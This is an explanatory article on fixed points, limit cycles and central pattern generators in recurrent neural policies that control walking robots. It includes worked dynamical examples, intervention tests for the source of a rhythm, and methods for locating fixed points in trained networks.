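# Fixed points and limit cycles in recurrent locomotion and manipulation policies, and whether separately trained policies share them

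## What are fixed points and limit cycles in a recurrent control policy?

A recurrent control policy is a neural network that steers a robot or a simulated body using the current sensor readings and a hidden state, which is a vector of internal activity that the network updates at every time step. Since each hidden state depends on the previous one and the latest input, the network is a dynamical system and can have fixed points and limit cycles. A *fixed point* is a state that the update rule maps to itself. A *limit cycle* is an isolated closed loop of states, and if it is stable, the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Either can help explain a trained policy's behavior. For example, a robot may stand still because its hidden state has settled at a fixed point.

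However, an engineer who repeats the training with different random numbers, or with another kind of network, gets different weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes). The second robot may still walk as well as the first. Does the explanation of the first policy also hold for the second?

### The policy and the body

Let h(t) be the hidden state at time step t, o(t) the observation, a(t) the action, and s(t) the physical state of the body and its surroundings. The policy consists of two functions:

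h(t+1) = F(h(t), o(t))

a(t) = π(h(t), o(t))

The body and its surroundings supply a third:

s(t+1) = G(s(t), a(t))

The sensors compute o(t) from s(t). F is the memory update, π turns memory and observation into an action, and G is the physics.

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, trained a walking policy for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its observation has 36 numbers: the velocity and orientation of the body, the velocity that the operator commands, and the angles and speeds of the joints. The action is 12 motor torques, three for each leg, and the hidden state has 256 components. The observation omits some information, such as the accelerations that result when something shoves the robot. The policy can only account for such information by using its hidden state to combine observations over time.

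There are two ways to study these equations. One is to remove the body and hold the observation at a constant value o\*, which leaves h(t+1) = F(h(t), o\*). These are the *isolated dynamics* of the policy. Each choice of o\* gives a separate system, and the fixed points of these systems can differ. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a different constant input, and found a separate fixed point for each input. A common choice is to set the input to zero. In the ANYmal policy, however, Rush and colleagues point out that zero sensory input does not mean zero input to the recurrent layer, because the layers before it add constants.

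The other way is to include the body and follow the joint state (s, h). In this *closed loop*, the action changes the body, the body changes the observation, and the observation changes the hidden state. Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, argued for this view of behaviour in general. He treated the nervous system, body and environment as three dynamical systems in constant interaction, and behaviour as a trajectory of the whole that cannot properly be credited to any one part. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, use the same joint state for agents in mazes and video games. They add sudden jumps to it because the end of an episode puts the agent back at the start while its hidden state carries on.

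### Stability, in two dimensions

The closed loop and the isolated network can disagree about something as basic as stability. A small example from Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, is enough to see how. A unit mass slides along a line with position p and velocity v, and a controller applies a force u to bring it to rest at zero:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t)

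v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

Suppose the force is u = −k₁p − k₂v, a pull towards the target plus a brake. Each step then multiplies the pair (p, v) by the matrix

M = [ 1, 1 ; −k₁, 1−k₂ ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Rest at the target is a fixed point. What becomes of a small deviation from it depends on the eigenvalues of M, the numbers λ for which M acts on some direction simply by multiplying it by λ. After n steps the deviation along that direction has grown or shrunk by λⁿ, so it dies out if |λ| is below 1 and blows up if |λ| is above 1. Eigenvalues can also come as a complex pair, r(cos θ ± i sin θ). The state then turns through an angle θ at every step, in suitable coordinates, while its distance from the fixed point changes by the factor r. On a plot of the complex plane the border between stable and unstable is the circle of radius 1 around the origin, the unit circle.

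With k₁ = 0.04 and no brake, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, just outside the unit circle at about 1.02 from the origin. The mass swings back and forth about once every 32 steps, and each swing is nearly 1.9 times as wide as the last. Adding a brake of k₂ = 0.1 moves the eigenvalues to roughly 0.95 ± 0.19i, which are 0.97 from the origin. The period barely changes, but each swing is less than two fifths as wide as the one before.

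Braking requires the velocity, but Ger and Barak let their network observe only the position. Early in training, the joint system of network and body was unstable. The network learned to push against the position error, and the swings grew. Progress then stalled until the recurrent weights had changed enough for the network to infer velocity from past positions, at which point the eigenvalues of the joint system moved inside the unit circle. In the linear version of their analysis, the recurrent weights are negligible during the early stage. Such a network is very stable in isolation, since its hidden state reaches its resting value in one step if the position is held constant, yet the mass it controls swings further and further out. Ger and Barak therefore combine the body and the network in a single matrix and track its eigenvalues instead of the network's.

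Real policies are nonlinear, but close to a fixed point a smooth update rule behaves almost like a linear map. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian, which contains the rule's partial derivatives at the fixed point. If all the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, the fixed point is an *attractor*, and nearby states converge to it. If all lie outside, it is a *repeller*. If some lie inside and the rest outside, it is a *saddle*, and nearby states approach it along some directions and move away along others. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting states that converge to it.

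Sussillo and Barak found that saddles can help a network switch between memories. They trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. Each of its three outputs had to show the sign (plus or minus) of the last brief pulse on its own input. With the inputs at rest, the trained network had 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the rest were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between memories. When Sussillo and Barak increased the strength of a pulse step by step, the hidden state passed closer and closer to a saddle, then crossed to the other side and into the neighbouring attractor. Nobody had designed the network to have saddles, and some pairs of memories had more than one between them.

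### Limit cycles and phase

A linear map can produce rotation but never a limit cycle. If its complex eigenvalues lie exactly on the unit circle, every starting state travels round a loop of its own, and a push moves the system to a different loop for good. A limit cycle is isolated, with no other closed loop right beside it, and that takes nonlinearity. The simplest case is easiest to write with a distance r from the origin and an angle φ:

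r(t+1) = r(t) + 0.1 · r(t) · (1 − r(t)²)

φ(t+1) = φ(t) + 10°

The origin is a repelling fixed point, since a small r grows by about a tenth per step. The circle r = 1 is attracting. If a state is slightly inside or outside the circle, its distance from the circle shrinks by about a fifth at each step, and it goes around once every 36 steps.

Nothing in the second equation corrects the angle, so two runs that start 30° apart in *phase*, or position along the cycle, will still be 30° apart a thousand steps later. Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, uses this to distinguish the two kinds of attractor, since small differences in starting conditions vanish near a point attractor but persist on a limit cycle as a fixed offset in phase. A stable cycle therefore fixes the form of a repeated movement but allows its timing to be adjusted.

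In a walking robot, the obvious place to look for a cycle is the combined state of the legs and the policy's hidden state, which repeat together. A loop in the hidden state alone does not show whether the policy is a central pattern generator or is just following the legs. A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input.

### What each structure could do for a controller

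A fixed point can hold a posture. *Dynamic neural fields as a step toward cognitive neuromorphic architectures* describes motor control as a process in which the neural system sets an attractor for the position, velocity or force of a limb, and the controller corrects any deviation from it. Several fixed points can store a goal, because the one the system settles at depends on earlier inputs, as in the three-bit network. For example, a policy controlling a hand could use two fixed points to store which of two objects to pick up.

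The phase of a limit cycle can time a stride by marking when each leg should swing. A reach is driven by a *transient*, the path that the state takes before it settles. Because a reach has a beginning and an end, neither a fixed point nor a limit cycle describes it well while it is under way.

Most of the evidence for this division of labour comes from animals. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues report in their review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) that activity in the motor cortex traces ellipses, "likely generated by limit cycles", when monkeys turn a pedal, and oscillates briefly after preparation ends when they reach for a target. If neural activity is disturbed while mice wait for a signal to lick, it either returns quickly to the planned choice or flips to the other one, as it would if each choice had a separate attractor.

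Still, rhythmic movement does not prove that a limit cycle produces it. Bruno, Frost and Humphries (2017), in *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion*, recorded the neurons that drive crawling in the sea slug *Aplysia*. The activity kept circling and returned to its orbit after a disturbance, as it would on a limit cycle. But the orbit slowly decayed, so it was a spiral, more like the braked mass than the circle at r = 1. Li and colleagues are similarly cautious about artificial agents. Their tasks restart repeatedly, which favours cycles, and they suggest that policies for continuous control might rely on fixed points or even chaos.

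### Which policies, and the same in what sense?

The *architecture* of a policy is the form of F. In a "vanilla" recurrent neural network (RNN), F multiplies the hidden state and the observation by weight matrices, adds the results and passes the sum through a squashing function such as tanh. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds gates, which set how much of the old state is kept at each step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has gates, and its hidden state h consists of two vectors, a cell state and an output state. In the ANYmal policy, each has 128 of the 256 components of h. State-space models such as Mamba use an update that is linear in the hidden state, with coefficients that depend on the input. With constant input, a single such layer reduces to a linear map plus a constant, so it cannot have a limit cycle on its own.

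All of these carry a state forward, but many successful robot controllers do not. Some receive a stack of recent observations in place of a memory, and others receive a clock signal from the computer to keep time. A robot with such a controller can still walk in a stable cycle because its body has a state, but there is no F and therefore no isolated dynamics to compare.

A *seed* is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. It determines the initial weights and the chance events of training, such as the terrain the robot meets or the noise on its sensors. Seeds can matter a good deal. Beer evolved small networks to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, in fourteen runs with different seeds and minor changes of protocol. Seven scored above 90 per cent. He analysed the best one in depth, arguing that we must be able to explain a single agent before looking for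 principles common to many. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the other six work the same way.

Two policies can work "the same way" in at least three senses. They may have the same *behaviour*, moving the body alike, or at least equally well, in the same situation. They may have the same *geometry of activity*, so that their hidden states trace out the same shapes after rotation or rescaling. Or they may follow the same *rule of evolution*, so that some relabelling of states turns one policy's update into the other's. Topological conjugacy is the exact version of this third sense, and dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) is an approximate measure of it.

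A match in geometry, rule or behaviour does not guarantee a match in the others. Started at r = 1, the map with the attracting circle and a plain rotation by 10° per step produce identical trajectories, so any comparison of shapes would call them equal. Their rules differ, however. If both are moved out to r = 1.2, the first returns to the circle and the second stays at 1.2. Conversely, stretching one axis of a policy's hidden state tenfold and compensating in the weights changes the shapes but not the behaviour or, up to relabelling, the rule. Behaviour is the weakest guide, because π may ignore whole directions of the hidden state, and whatever happens along those directions never reaches the motors.

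The distinction also shows up in trained networks. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that training on the same task produced several internal structures with the same input-output relation. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared many networks on three tasks and found that the geometry of activity varied considerably with the architecture, while the arrangement of fixed points varied far less. Whether those networks count as similar therefore depends on which property is compared. Yet according to *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), researchers who compare networks seldom define what they mean by a "solution" or a "mechanism".

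## Does a cycling hidden state mean that the policy makes its own rhythm?

A robot that walks steadily repeats its joint angles at every stride. Its policy takes those angles as input, and a recurrent network usually responds to a repeating input with a repeating hidden state. A plot of the hidden state can therefore show a loop even if the network could not produce one without that input.

The network may generate the rhythm itself, which would make it a central pattern generator (CPG). The rhythm may instead arise only because the network and the body drive each other, or it may come from a clock signal that the designer feeds into the network along with the sensor readings.

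### A rhythm that neither part can make alone

Take a network with a single hidden unit h and a body with a single variable s, say the displacement of a leg from its middle position:

h(t+1) = 0.95h(t) + 0.4s(t)

s(t+1) = 0.95s(t) − 0.4 tanh(h(t))

At each step, the network keeps 95 per cent of its state and adds a share of the sensor reading. The leg drifts 5 per cent of the way back towards the middle, and a motor pushes it in the direction opposite to the sign of h. The tanh limits how hard the motor can push.

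If the leg is clamped at a constant s\*, the hidden unit settles at 8s\*, where the 5 per cent it loses each step equals the 0.4s\* it gains. Its distance from that value shrinks by 5 per cent per step. If h is clamped at h\* instead, the leg settles at −8 tanh(h\*). Each part therefore has one attracting fixed point under a constant input, and no other fixed points or cycles.

Joined, the two parts still have a fixed point at the origin, but it no longer attracts. For small h, tanh(h) is almost equal to h, and the matrix of the joint system is

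[ 0.95, 0.4 ; −0.4, 0.95 ]

Its eigenvalues are 0.95 ± 0.4i, which have magnitude of about 1.03, so a small deviation turns through 23° and grows by 3 per cent at each step. The deviation grows because h lags behind the leg. When the leg swings back through the middle, h is still positive from the previous half of the swing, so the motor keeps pushing the leg out to the other side.

The limit on the motor stops the growth. Over a large swing, tanh behaves roughly like a straight line with a slope k below 1. The eigenvalues then have magnitude √(0.9025 + 0.16k), which equals 1 when k is about 0.61. Smaller swings have a higher k and grow, while larger swings have a lower k and shrink, so the closed loop settles into a stable limit cycle in which h reaches about 1.8 on either side of zero and s about 1.4. The state turns by 18° per step, so each cycle takes about 20 steps.

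The network is a *contraction*, meaning that the distance between trajectories receiving the same input shrinks, here by 5 per cent per step. It contains no oscillator, but an experimenter who recorded only h would see a clean oscillation that recovers from disturbances.

### The same loop from an oscillator or a clock

Now suppose that s is a second hidden unit instead of a leg. The two equations stay the same, and the network sends h to the motors without reading any sensor. This network cycles every 20 steps with no rhythmic input, so it is a CPG. The recorded activity is the same in both cases, so a plot of it does not show whether s is part of the network or the body.

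A clock can produce much the same picture. Replace the leg's signal with a sine wave from the computer:

h(t+1) = 0.95h(t) + 0.4 sin(2πt/20)

The hidden unit now swings between about −1.3 and 1.3, again once every 20 steps. This is a *driven cycle*, a repeating path that exists only because the input repeats. Two copies of the network that start from different values of h converge on this path, with 36 per cent of the difference between them left after one cycle and less than 5 per cent after three. A task that restarts at regular intervals can drive a hidden state in the same way.

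### Interventions that separate the cases

Because the plots look the same in each case, an experimenter has to intervene to find the source of the rhythm. The most direct test is to hold every input constant. An oscillator will keep cycling, while a contracting network will settle to a fixed point. If the network settles, the rhythm could come from the body or the clock, and the experimenter can distinguish between them with a phase shift.

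The equations for the network and the leg do not contain the time t itself, so if a sequence of states satisfies them, the same sequence started five steps later does too. The system therefore cannot correct a deviation that only moves the joint state forward along its cycle. *Floquet multipliers* are the factors by which small deviations from a cycle grow or shrink over one full lap. A self-sustained cycle has a multiplier of 1 along the direction of travel, and in an ordinary stable cycle the others are smaller than 1 in size. The clock-driven equation does contain t, and its only multiplier is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 0.36, so a shift in phase fades like any other deviation.

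| Intervention | The network is an oscillator | The rhythm arises through the body | A clock drives a contracting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all inputs constant | Keeps cycling | Settles to a fixed point | Settles to a fixed point |
| Set the hidden state to zero once | Cycle returns, usually with a new phase | Cycle returns, usually with a new phase | Cycle returns with the old phase |
| Shift the hidden state along the cycle | Phase shift lasts | Phase shift lasts, at least in part | Phase shift disappears |
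| Make the same shift while replaying recorded inputs | Phase shift lasts, unless the input pulls the oscillator back into step | Phase shift disappears | Phase shift disappears |

The replay in the last row shows that the network and leg store the phase together. With the real leg attached, a shift in h changes the motor command and therefore the leg's movement, so the altered timing persists. A recording doesn't respond to h, so the contracting network returns to the recording's timing.

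When the input is held constant, a network may oscillate at some values and come to rest at others. Zero is a poor choice if the sensors never read zero during walking, so it makes sense to try a range of values from the actual gait and several starting hidden states. The experimenter must also run the network long enough to tell a limit cycle from a decaying spiral, since the two could look alike in a brief recording. Bruno and colleagues found such a spiral in the sea slug during fictive locomotion, in which the nervous system produces the motor rhythm without the movement.

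Resetting the hidden state mainly measures how much the movement depends on memory. If an action depends almost entirely on the current sensor readings, erasing h makes little difference. In the worked example, the outcome also depends on timing. When h is at its peak, the leg is near the middle of its swing, so setting h to zero puts the combined state of h and the leg close to the repelling fixed point. The swings then take about a hundred steps to regain their size, and a real robot might fall over during that time.

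Shifting h doesn't move the leg, so the combined state of network and body lands off the cycle. Part of the deviation fades, and the rest remains as a change in timing whose size depends on when in the cycle h was shifted. A single trial could therefore happen to show almost no lasting effect. Rush and colleagues carried out both interventions on their ANYmal policies, and pushes along the hidden state's direction of travel did shift the phase of the gait. Those policies receive no clock signal, so either an oscillator in the network or a feedback loop through the body would produce this result.

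Another possibility is to alter the body. If the leg in the worked example loses 3 per cent of its displacement per step instead of 5, the period grows from about 20 steps to about 22, while a clock-driven network keeps its period of 20. *Control Mechanisms in Oscillatory Motor Behavior* reports that when people moved a forearm rhythmically, extra inertia simulated by a robotic device slowed the movement. This is expected of a feedback loop without a clock, although other features looked more like planning of the force in advance. A change of period does not rule out a CPG, however. In *Coupling the Neural and Physical Dynamics in Rhythmic Movements*, a simulated neural oscillator drives a pendulum-like limb, and the pair runs more slowly without sensory feedback, so the body affects the frequency even though the network is a genuine oscillator.

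### Rhythm without the senses

The concept of a CPG comes from experiments that did the biological equivalent of holding the input constant. Physiologists cut the sensory nerves from the limbs, or removed the spinal cord from the body, and tested whether the isolated circuits still produced a rhythm. *Variational analysis of sensory feedback mechanisms in powerstroke–recovery systems* credits earlier work, including papers by Brown from 1911 and 1914, with the finding that central circuits can produce rhythmic motor output on their own. Later experimenters obtained a walking-like alternation from the isolated spinal cord of newborn rats.

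It is harder to establish what such a rhythm does in the intact animal. Arthur Kuo studied this question in 2002 by modeling a limb as a pendulum. He found weaknesses in both pure feedforward control, where an oscillator issues motor commands without feedback from the limb, and pure feedback control, where the commands depend only on sensory signals. He proposed a combination in which the neural oscillator is an internal model that predicts the limb's motion, and sensory errors correct the prediction. In this view, the oscillator filters sensory information rather than generating the commands, but it can still produce fictive locomotion if the sensory signal is removed.

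*An optimality principle for locomotor central pattern generators* (Ryu and Kuo, 2021) extended the idea to a simulated two-legged walker. A single gain, L, set how strongly the sensors corrected the internal prediction, from zero (pure feedforward) to infinity (pure feedback). Without noise, the walker moved identically at every setting. After one sharp push on the swinging leg, the feedforward version fell within about two steps, while the feedback version recovered. Sensor noise made the feedback version fall within a few steps but did not affect the feedforward version. With noise applied to both the body and the sensors, the value of L that Ryu and Kuo had calculated to minimise prediction error also gave the most energy-efficient walking and the fewest falls. Larger disturbances to the body raised the best value of L, and noisier sensors lowered it.

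They then cut the sensory connection in two ways. Removing the error signal, which amounts to treating the prediction as always right, left a rhythm with normal frequency and amplitude. Removing the measurement itself and roughly halving the gain left a slower, weaker rhythm. Ryu and Kuo argue that neither result is evidence of an intrinsic rhythm. The model of the legs keeps predicting movement, the controller responds to the prediction, and a copy of the resulting command feeds the next prediction.

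The worked example can be extended to show why this matters for trained policies. Give the network a second unit, ŝ, that estimates the position of the leg:

h(t+1) = 0.95h(t) + 0.4ŝ(t)

ŝ(t+1) = 0.95ŝ(t) − 0.4 tanh(h(t)) + L(s(t) − ŝ(t))

The leg obeys the same equation as before. Once the estimate ŝ equals s, the error term is zero, so for any L between 0 and 1 the network and the leg trace the original 20-step cycle. If an experimenter deletes the error term, the network becomes the two-unit oscillator and continues at full strength. If the experimenter holds the sensor reading s at zero, the correction pulls the estimate towards zero at every step. The eigenvalues at the origin then have magnitude √(1.0625 − 0.95L), so the rhythm weakens but survives when L is below about 0.066 and dies out when L is larger.

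Thus policies with the same gait and the same hidden activity can give opposite results when their inputs are held constant, possibly because of a difference in one number. In a trained network, the experimenter can hold the observation constant but will rarely find the error as a separate signal to delete. A rhythm that persists under constant input shows that the network can oscillate, but not whether it sets the timing during ordinary walking. The shift and replay tests address that question more directly.

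### What training has to do with it

If several mechanisms can produce the same gait, training conditions may determine which one develops. Randall Beer and John Gallagher tested this in *Evolving dynamical neural networks for adaptive behavior* (1992). They evolved the weights of small recurrent networks that moved the legs of a simulated insect, and varied whether the networks could use a leg-angle sensor during evolution. When networks that had always had the sensor lost it, their stepping broke down. Networks that never had it generated their own rhythm. When the sensor was available only some of the time, evolution produced mixed networks, which could step without the sensor but used it when it was available.

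The task and the kind of network stayed the same, so the reliability of the sensor determined which mechanism appeared. Gallagher continued to study mixed-mode controllers in *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking* (2001), which analysed nearly four hundred controllers for a single leg. These were evolved with unreliable sensing and a body whose physical properties could change.

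Ryu and Kuo reach a similar expectation from control theory. They suggest that an ordinary neural network with a suitable objective could learn the equivalent of their estimator. It should rely heavily on its internal model when the sensors are noisy and the disturbances small, and on its sensors in the opposite case. They offer this as a hypothesis to test on artificial networks. They also note that many internal arrangements can perform the same estimation, so even identical noise would not determine how the hidden units represent the leg.

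An engineer comparing two walking policies therefore needs to account for the noise and pushes used to train each one. If one policy was trained with perfect sensors and the other with faulty sensors, a difference in their dynamics is little evidence of the random seed's effect.

Walking over difficult ground does not require an internal rhythm either. Solomon, Locascio and Hartmann (2012), in *Linear reactive control for efficient 2D and 3D bipedal walking*, evolved purely reactive, linear controllers for simulated two-legged walkers on rough terrain. These controllers have no memory, so they cannot oscillate on their own, and the rhythm must arise through the body and its contact with the ground. This weakens the argument that a policy that walks well must contain a CPG, but a recurrent policy does have memory and could still develop one.

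### Policies with a built-in rhythm

Some designers supply the rhythm, so the policy doesn't have to make its own. The simplest way is to add a clock to the observation, often as a sine and a cosine that repeat once per stride. Rush and colleagues mention this as an option for systems with a periodic reward, such as one where the reward for having a foot on the ground depends on the time. The sine and cosine already trace a circle, so a circle in the hidden state may be little more than a copy of the input. If two policies receive the same clock, their hidden cycles will share a period, and perhaps a shape, for that reason alone.

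Holding the clock input constant while the other sensors stay active tests whether the policy needs the clock to walk. If the robot keeps walking, the network itself or the feedback loop through the body can sustain the rhythm. If the robot stops, the gait depends on the clock, although the network may still use its memory for other purposes, such as estimating a push.

Other designs place oscillators between the policy and the motors. In CPG-RL, which Guillaume Bellegarda and Auke Ijspeert introduced in 2022, each leg of a four-legged robot has its own oscillator. The policy adjusts the oscillators' frequency and amplitude, and a fixed formula converts their state into foot positions. Unlike a clock, the oscillators respond to the policy, so a stumble can change the timing of the next step.

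When a controller includes oscillators, whether the policy makes its own rhythm depends on what counts as the policy. The trained network may be a feedforward one that reads the oscillators' phases as inputs. It will not cycle if those inputs are held constant, but the complete controller will. It is sensible to treat the oscillators' state as part of the hidden state, because the controller updates it and carries it from step to step. Shifting the phase of all the oscillators together should then have a lasting effect on the timing of the gait, as in any other self-sustained system.

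A built-in rhythm also affects what a controller can learn. *Versatile modular neural locomotion control with fast learning* (2021) describes a controller in which a CPG supplies a natural gait and learning adds modules for particular behaviours. The CPG acts as a strong prior, favouring certain movements before learning begins. *A novel approach to locomotion learning* combines reinforcement learning with four coupled oscillating cells, one for each main joint. Changing the couplings can turn one gait into another. If separately trained controllers of these kinds share a limit cycle, the designer built in much of it, so the agreement is weak evidence that learning tends towards a common solution.

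### Several gaits in one network

Animals use several gaits with the same legs. A single network could produce them by changing its parameters for each gait, or it could hold several limit cycles at once, each with its own basin of attraction. *An eight-neuron network for quadruped locomotion with hip-knee joint control* (2024) takes the first approach, with a separate set of control parameters for each of walking, trotting, pacing, bounding and pronking (jumping off all four legs together). *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) keeps the connections fixed and uses a modulating input to switch between gallop and trot. The input determines which neurons fire in bursts and which fire steadily, and the bursting neurons set the rhythm of the neurons that drive the muscles.

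A network of 24 artificial neurons, presented by Brown University in 2026, stores the five gaits of the eight-neuron model simultaneously and changes gait without adjusting its parameters (*Artificial neural network reproduces gait patterns of four-legged animals*). Londono Alvarez (2024) explains the construction in *Attractor-Based Models for Sequences and Pattern Generation in Neural Circuits*. Each unit adds up its inputs and, if the total is negative, outputs zero. No unit oscillates by itself, and the rhythm comes from the pattern of connections. That pattern has to be asymmetric, because networks of this type with symmetric connections have only fixed points as stable attractors.

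Londono Alvarez first built a separate network for each gait. For the bound, for example, she put the two front legs in one group and the two back legs in another, and placed an auxiliary unit on each path between them so that activity would travel in a ring. She then merged the five networks by letting them share units. Four units represent the legs and take part in every gait, four more are common to the bound, pace and trot, and the other sixteen belong to single gaits. A brief pulse to one of a gait's own units moves the network into that gait from any other. Leaving the walk or the pronk takes a stronger pulse, which suggests that they have larger basins of attraction.

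Mathematical results predict the arrangement of fixed points in the five separate networks over a wide range of parameters. They do not cover the merged network, whose gaits Londono Alvarez confirmed by simulation. She also connected the merged network to a counting network, which steps through a series of fixed points as it receives identical pulses. Each fixed point selects a gait, so the combined network can run through a stored sequence of gaits, using fixed points to keep its place and limit cycles to produce the movement.

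This model is a CPG by any of the tests above, since its input is constant between pulses. It is limited evidence about robot policies because Londono Alvarez designed the connections by hand and the model has no body that could disturb or sustain the rhythm. It does show that a small recurrent network can hold several walking rhythms under one constant input. Testing a policy from a single starting hidden state might therefore miss other cycles. In a policy that takes a commanded speed as input, a change of gait may instead reflect a change in the isolated dynamics, because each command defines a different system.

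The dissertation also describes a case of degeneracy, in which two different networks of this type reproduce the same limit cycle. So even when tests have shown that a network generates its rhythm unaided, we cannot tell from the cycle which connections produce it.

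## How are fixed points and limit cycles found inside a trained policy?

An experimenter with a policy's weights can compute F exactly, start the network from any hidden state and, in a simulator, put the body in any posture. But F is nonlinear and h may have hundreds of components, so in most networks there is no formula for the fixed points and cycles.

### Searching for fixed points

The search needs a constant input. Let u\* be the value that reaches the recurrent layer while the observation stays at o\*. Running the network under u\* until it settles will find attractors, and running it backwards will find repellers. Sussillo and Barak point out that neither will find a saddle, so they minimise a function instead. For a policy that updates in discrete steps, this function is

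q(h) = ½‖F(h, u\*) − h‖²

which is half the squared length of the step that the network would take from h. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. An optimiser adjusts h to lower q. Because it follows the slope of q and not the network's own motion, it can end at a saddle that the network would leave.

Each run of the search finds at most one fixed point, so experimenters repeat it from many starting states. Sussillo and Barak drew 600 starting states at random from recordings of their three-bit memory network as it switched between memories. Rush and colleagues started from random hidden states. Recorded states keep the search near states the policy visits in use, while random ones may lead to fixed points that play no part in the behaviour. For an LSTM, the search has to vary the cell state and the output state together.

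Many runs end at the same point to within rounding error, so the experimenter merges the duplicates. Finally, the experimenter computes the Jacobian of F at each remaining point and uses its eigenvalues to classify the point as an attractor, a repeller or a saddle.

Repeating the search can't prove that it has found every fixed point. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* instead follows curves through the state space that lead from one fixed point to the next. In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), fixed points can also be found exactly. A ReLU outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on. As long as the same units stay on, the network's update is linear, and ordinary algebra gives the only possible fixed point for that pattern. The solution counts only if exactly the assumed units are on at that point, and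 otherwise it is called a "virtual" fixed point.

A network of M such units has 2^M patterns, too many to try one by one. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shortcut called SCYFI. It solves for a random pattern and, if the solution is virtual, solves again with the solution's own pattern. The same procedure finds *k-cycles*, sequences of k states that repeat exactly, by working with k patterns at once. In tests on two-unit networks, the number of combinations it examined grew roughly in proportion to k, whereas the number in an exhaustive search grows exponentially. In a network with about a million linear regions, trained on the voltage of a rodent neuron, SCYFI found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's spiking.

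LSTMs and GRUs use smooth functions, so they still need the approximate search. A k-cycle also has to last a whole number of steps, but a gait need not. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by letting the network evolve in continuous time. The method solves the motion exactly within each linear region and computes when it crosses into the next. To use it on an existing robot policy, an engineer would first have to fit such a network to the policy's activity, which could introduce new errors.

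### Slow points

The minimisation sometimes stops at a state where q is small but not zero. This can happen where the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 1, because q may then have a local minimum without a fixed point. Such a state can still matter, as a single unit shows:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u)

For any constant u between about −0.53 and 0.53, this unit has three fixed points: an attractor at each end of its range and a repeller between them. As u rises past 0.53, the lower attractor and the repeller meet and disappear. At u = 0.55 only the upper attractor is left, but a unit started at h = −1 still needs 26 steps to pass zero, and then only two more to reach 0.94. It spends most of those 26 steps near h = −0.72, where h changes by less than 0.01 per step. Sussillo and Barak call a state like this the *ghost* of a fixed point.

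More generally, a *slow point* is any state from which the network moves so little that a linear approximation still describes the dynamics nearby. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required remembering two numbers. An ideal memory for this task would be a plane of fixed points. The trained network had just two fixed points, in a sheet of slow points with q below 0.0001. Sussillo and Barak had to simulate 1,000 seconds to map the drift across the sheet. A normal trial lasted only about 30 seconds, so the drift within a trial was small enough for the sheet to serve as a memory.

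Adding random noise to the weights made every slow point faster and left one fixed point away from the sheet, but the sheet stayed roughly where it had been and the network still performed the task with a small error. Two policies could therefore differ in their exact fixed points and still store information in much the same way. How slow a point must be to count depends on how long the policy has to remember, so a single cut-off for q will not suit every task.

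### Which constant input?

The single unit also shows why the number of fixed points depends on u\*. If the layers before it add a constant of 0.6, an experimenter who sets the sensors to zero gives the unit an input of 0.6 and finds one fixed point. Another, who sets the input of the recurrent layer itself to zero, finds three. If the input is 0.3 when the robot stands still and averages 0.8 over a stride, the unit has three fixed points at the standing input and one at the stride average. All four results are correct, each for a different constant input to the unit.

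The ANYmal policies have such constants, namely the bias terms in the layers before the LSTM. A zero reading may also be unusual for the robot. Zero joint angles may not match its standing posture, and a zero velocity command means stop.

Sensor readings averaged over walking may not describe a situation that ever occurs, unlike readings from a robot standing at rest. If a foot is on the ground for half of each stride, its contact sensor averages 0.5, a value the sensor never produces. The layers before the memory are nonlinear, so passing the average observation through them also gives a different u\* from averaging their outputs over the stride.

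It is again safer to try inputs from many moments of the gait and follow the fixed points from one input to the next, because the number of fixed points can change with the input. A count is therefore of little use unless the input is reported with it. In their sine-wave network, Sussillo and Barak found one fixed point for most of the 51 inputs but two for the four slowest waves, with the second lying outside the loop.

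### Fixed points that the policy never visits

In the sine-wave network, the hidden state circled the relevant fixed point at a distance. The fixed point had two unstable directions with complex eigenvalues, and the frequency predicted from these eigenvalues agreed well with the frequency of the network's wave. Sussillo and Barak also checked that the linear approximation was still good at that distance. For every wave, the linear term was at least twice the size of the next term in the expansion.

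The network-and-leg example from the previous section shows why that check is necessary. The eigenvalues at the central fixed point turn the state by 23° per step, which predicts a period of about 16 steps. The real cycle takes about 20 because the motor saturates during large swings. The fixed point explains why the rhythm starts, but not the period or stability of the full-sized cycle.

Other fixed points may not affect behaviour. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues, 2023) calculated where the fixed points lie in a standard model of a chaotic network, and found them in a different shell of the state space from the network's activity. A trained policy may not resemble that model, but it is worth measuring how far each fixed point lies from the states the policy visits, using all the dimensions of h.

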